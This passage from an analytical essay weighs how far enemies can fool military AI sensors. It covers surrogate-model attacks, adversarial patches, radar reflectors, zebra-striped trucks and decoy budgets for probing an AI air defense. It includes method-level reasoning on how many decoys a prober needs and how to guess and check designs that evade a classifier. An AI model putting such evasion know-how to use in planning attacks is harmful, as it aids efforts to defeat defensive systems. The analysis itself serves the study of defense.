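| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the target model and guessed its design wrong caused most of the possible loss in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the surrogate's training images to imitate an enemy with a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%.

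These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that attackers need a lot of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all five attacks would have disrupted the system, and suggest that using CIFAR-10 may have made the attacker's task easier. Its images are so uniform that a surrogate can easily resemble the target. A country trying to imitate a foreign radar-echo classifier would have no such dataset to train on. The attacker could also change every pixel digitally, which nobody can do to a radar's input from outside.

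In the table, this method of attack lowered accuracy by only ten points more with perfect knowledge than with no knowledge, so probing could have added ten points at most. Probing would matter more to an attacker with a poor surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a defense that resembles a reserve mode. The defender divides its training data into three parts, trains a model on each and keeps two unused in case an enemy steals the first. Each model has less data to learn from. Under the attack that had left the single model at 18%, these models fell to between 10% and 12%, so the defense did more harm than good unless theft was likely.

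### Patches on a jeep and reflectors on a screen

In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues printed colorful patches designed to confuse object-detection software, attached them to a Jeep Wrangler and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three models they were targeting. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. In the real footage, the patches sometimes caused a model to detect the jeep as two objects, but they stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that a patch might have to be at least the size of a football field to work against aircraft at realistic distances.

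This is the skeptics' best evidence, because the attacker had every advantage except control of the camera. One supporting calculation is weaker. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, a camera recording 30 frames per second would still catch the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. They assume that when the patch fails in one frame, it is no more likely to fail in the next. But neighboring frames are almost identical, so the failures would probably come in long runs, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer between runs.

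They tested radar images only in simulation, with foot-wide metal reflectors placed on top of vehicles. The model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100, while reflectors scattered at random made no difference. Retraining the model on images that included the reflectors raised its score to 56, but a defender can retrain only after noticing the trick, and Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks which make a model miss things are hard to notice.

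Zhang and colleagues' audio test is often the most persuasive part of the case for simple tricks, but it tested an elaborate attack on software that identifies speakers, when the attack was built to fool software that transcribes speech. It is not surprising that the attack did worse than the simple tricks. Although it requires full knowledge of the model, it only reduced accuracy at recognizing Mandarin speakers from 82% to 70%, while plain static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%.

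All of these experiments were about hiding. Zhang and colleagues left decoys, which cause false alarms, for future work, but observed in a note that decoys could give the defender examples to train on. An enemy who sends hundreds of decoys past a model may help improve it if the defender can later identify the decoys among its detections, which is easier when they crash on the defender's territory.

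### Access to the model's surroundings

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems that the American nonprofit has kept up to date through 2026, supports treating probing as access. It describes access to a model as a range, from full knowledge of the model's internals to "access to the physical environment" where the system collects its data. By this standard, anyone who can fly a drone past a radar has some access to the model that processes the radar's data.

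ATLAS supports the claim that a prober has access, but not that the prober has query access. MITRE repeats the ATLAS definition of *Physical Environment Access* on a companion site about defenses. That entry explains that an attacker can influence a model by changing what its sensors collect. The definition covers sending inputs but does not mention seeing outputs. ATLAS has a separate entry for checking that an attack works, which the attacker does through a programming interface or on an offline copy of the model. It also associates black-box optimization, the search for a fooling input by repeated queries, with a programming interface. In one ATLAS example, the attacker checks an attack digitally and only later uses it in the physical world.

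A stronger reason to take probing seriously is MITRE's remark, also in ATLAS, that an attacker may check an attack once and then use it against many devices running copies of the same model. Radars with the same software share a model, so an enemy who flies decoys past twenty of them is in effect querying one model twenty times, and a weakness found at one site should exist at all of them. Gun crews in neighboring towns have different habits, so what a prober learns about one may be wrong about another. A model is also easier to study than a crew because it does not get tired, change shifts or remember last night's raid unless its designers arranged for that.

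### Between a black box and a hidden box

*Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a US Army Cyber Institute briefing, offers a more useful set of categories by adding a "hidden box" to the usual white box and black box. An attacker facing a black box can examine its inputs and outputs, as with a captured device whose contents are locked or a remote service that allows repeated queries. An attacker facing a hidden box has no direct access and must rely on assumptions. For example, an enemy might predict how American surveillance units will behave and guess from that what kind of AI they use.

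The terms "black box" and "hidden box" are not used consistently. The least informed attacker in RAND's experiment never queried the target, which would make the model a hidden box, but Zhang and colleagues call this a black-box attack. Bastian also uses "black box" for a test on face-recognition software in which the attacker had no information about the target and built a surrogate with a different design and different training data. The resulting attacks still had a substantial effect over 100,000 pairs of photographs. Both studies are therefore evidence that an enemy can do harm without probing, but neither measured what probing adds.

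Field probing falls somewhere between the two categories, depending on what the enemy can observe. If the enemy can intercept the message in which the software labels a track as hostile, it has something close to black-box access. The CIA had this kind of channel in the 1960s, when it listened to Soviet operators reporting aircraft that did not exist. If the enemy sees only that a missile was launched, it learns how the whole defense responded, and the model may have played only a small part in that response. If it knows only that a decoy did not come back, it is hardly better off than if it were guessing.

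Bastian lists limits on probing among the defenses against inputs designed to fool AI systems. An online service can limit probing by closing an account, but a commander cannot stop an enemy from launching drones. The commander can only reduce what the enemy learns from each drone, mostly by the old methods of keeping radars off and holding fire.

### What happens to a query in the field

To have query access, an attacker must be able to choose inputs, observe the responses, and repeat this enough times while the system stays the same. Some of these conditions are harder to meet with fielded AI than with a laboratory model, and a few are easier to meet than with a human crew.

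An attacker altering a digital photograph can set more than 150,000 numbers independently, while a decoy's operator can set perhaps its speed, height, route and the size of its echo, which varies with the angle anyway. This rules out most of the fine adjustments that make laboratory attacks work, but it also gives the prober fewer combinations to search. If the model bases its decision mainly on those quantities, a decoy may be able to test most of what affects the decision.

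The battery's response is harder to interpret because it may not reflect the model's output. If the battery fires, the model may have labeled the decoy hostile, or the officer may have decided before looking at the label or relied on a camera elsewhere. If it holds fire, the model may have dismissed the decoy, the officer may have overruled the model, or the battery may be low on missiles. Even if the crew follows the model's advice nine times out of ten and the prober correctly reads the crew's action nine times out of ten, the prober will be wrong about the model's advice 18% of the time.

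Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, which would give the prober even more possible explanations for the defense's behavior. They also warn that combining sensors badly can be dangerous. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, discarding the record of her movements each time. An outsider probing a defense with this fault would see it fail to react but would not know why.

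Battlefield probing can match the volume of queries in many successful laboratory attacks. Owl Insight counted 6,421 Russian drones in November 2026, which is a comparable number. But those drones met different weapons, different weather and defending crews in different states of alert. They count as repeated queries only to the extent that the same model was making the decisions.

Whether the system stays the same depends on the defender. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would take days to weeks to develop a fix for an attack on an AI system, hours to install new software and weeks to retrain people. The time needed to notice the attack varies too much to estimate. A prober's findings may still be useful after an update. The RAND and face-recognition tests both showed that models with different designs and training data can share weaknesses. A model retrained on mostly the same data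 will probably keep some of its blind spots, unless the new data covers them.

### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian army trucks covered in white stripes. Ukraine had been attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometers behind the front with drones that use AI to help find targets. One of these drones, the American-made Hornet, reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, an operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone attacks it without further steering.

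Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the stripes would certainly affect a detector that had never been trained on them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas agreed, but expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the paint.

Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, was more doubtful. A striped truck is easier for a person to spot, an infrared camera may not register the paint, and Ukraine could train its drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. The idea has a precedent in the old tires that Russia began laying on its bombers' wings in 2023. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that the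 tires make it hard for many computer vision models to recognize an aircraft.

In Bastian's terms, this looks like an attack on a hidden box. Whoever chose the stripes needed to know only that the drones recognize trucks by their appearance. There is no public sign that Russia first tested the pattern on a captured drone, although a Hornet with a working computer would have been by far the best test equipment. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) quotes a pro-war Russian channel that thought the stripes were unlikely to work on current drones, and that only use in practice would settle the question.

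The Russians will learn very little from using the trucks about whether the paint fools Ukrainian software. A truck may arrive safely because it fooled a drone or because no drone saw it, and either the software or the operator may have identified a truck that was hit. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology program, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes the strike, so every hit reflects a person's judgment as well as the model's output. Ukrainian statements do not help either. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, a regimental commander promises to hit the trucks however Russia paints them, which he would presumably say whether or not the paint worked.

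Russia could compare losses among painted and unpainted trucks, but this would take a long time. Suppose, with invented figures, that drones destroy 5% of unpainted trucks on each trip and that paint halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, Russia would need records of about 900 trips by each kind of truck, on similar roads and under similar conditions. It would lose nearly 70 trucks on those trips. If Ukraine retrained its software halfway through, the records from before and after the change would apply to different models.

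Ukraine is in a better position than Russia to learn from the stripes. It has the video from its drones, and possibly a record of how the software classified each truck. Reviewers can find striped trucks that the software missed and add them to the training data. RFE/RL suggested that a second, swirling pattern might be Russia's next adaptation in this cycle. But Newdick's June 1 report already described both patterns, so they may just be by two different painters.

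### A budget for decoys

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how many decoys probing might require. Suppose a defense fires at anything with an echo above a certain size, and the prober divides the possible sizes into 1,024 levels. If every response were clear, the prober could find the right level with ten decoys by halving the remaining range each time.

Now suppose the prober misreads the response 20% of the time, taking a decision to fire for a decision to hold or the reverse. Information theory measures what an answer is worth in bits. One bit is the value of a reliable answer to a question that could equally well go either way. An answer that is wrong 20% of the time is worth at most

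1 + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits

Singling out one level among 1,024 takes ten bits, so the prober needs at least about 36 decoys on average, however cleverly it chooses them. A simple method is to send 15 decoys at each of the ten steps and go with the majority result, which takes 150 decoys and finds the right level about 96% of the time. At the estimated price of a Gerbera, 150 decoys would cost about $750,000, which a country at war can easily afford.

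The calculation assumes that the misreadings are independent. If the battery has orders to save missiles that night, all 15 decoys will get the same misleading response, and sending more will make the prober more confident in the wrong answer.

If each answer gave only 0.28 bits, matching the 328 queries of the RayS attack would require roughly 1,200 decoys. Matching the 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed to force one particular wrong label would require nearly ten million. Even with that many, a decoy's echo would vary too much for the tiny, exact changes these finer attacks depend on.

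A prober would do better to guess and then check. Suppose it has many crude decoy designs and one in nine really fools the model, roughly the success rate implied by a median of six tries. If the prober misreads 20% of the responses, a design that appears to work once has only a one-in-three chance of really working, but one that appears to work three times in a row has an 89% chance. If the prober drops each design at its first apparent failure, it would use about 21 decoys on average to find one that passes all three tests. This is probably the most realistic threat from probing, since it requires no surrogate model and no mathematics beyond counting. However, it works only if the same design looks roughly the same to the sensor each time.

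Time may be scarcer than decoys. To halve the possibilities, the prober has to see one result before choosing the next decoy. Drones that take off together on routes set before launch cannot do this. Whatever the prober learns from the first drone comes too late to change the others, so a night's salvo is a single adaptive round even if it contains 500 drones. A prober with fewer nights has to cover more levels at once. With perfectly clear responses, finding one level among 1,024 would take:

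| Nights | Decoys per night | Decoys in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Every figure in the table would be higher if some responses were misread. An attacker could fit more rounds of probing into a night by launching in waves a few hours apart, or by steering decoys over a live link, if it could interpret the responses that quickly.

Some laboratory attacks would suit salvos fairly well. The random test steps in one round of HopSkipJump do not depend on each other's results, so in principle one night's raid could carry out a whole round. But if the defender updates its software between rounds, the next round may start from a point that is no longer on the decision boundary.

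The same danger applies to the simple search for a threshold. A prober who spreads ten decoys over ten nights gives the defender more than a week to install new software or change its orders. Finishing in two nights takes about six times as many decoys, which is still cheap, and leaves the defender only one day to react.
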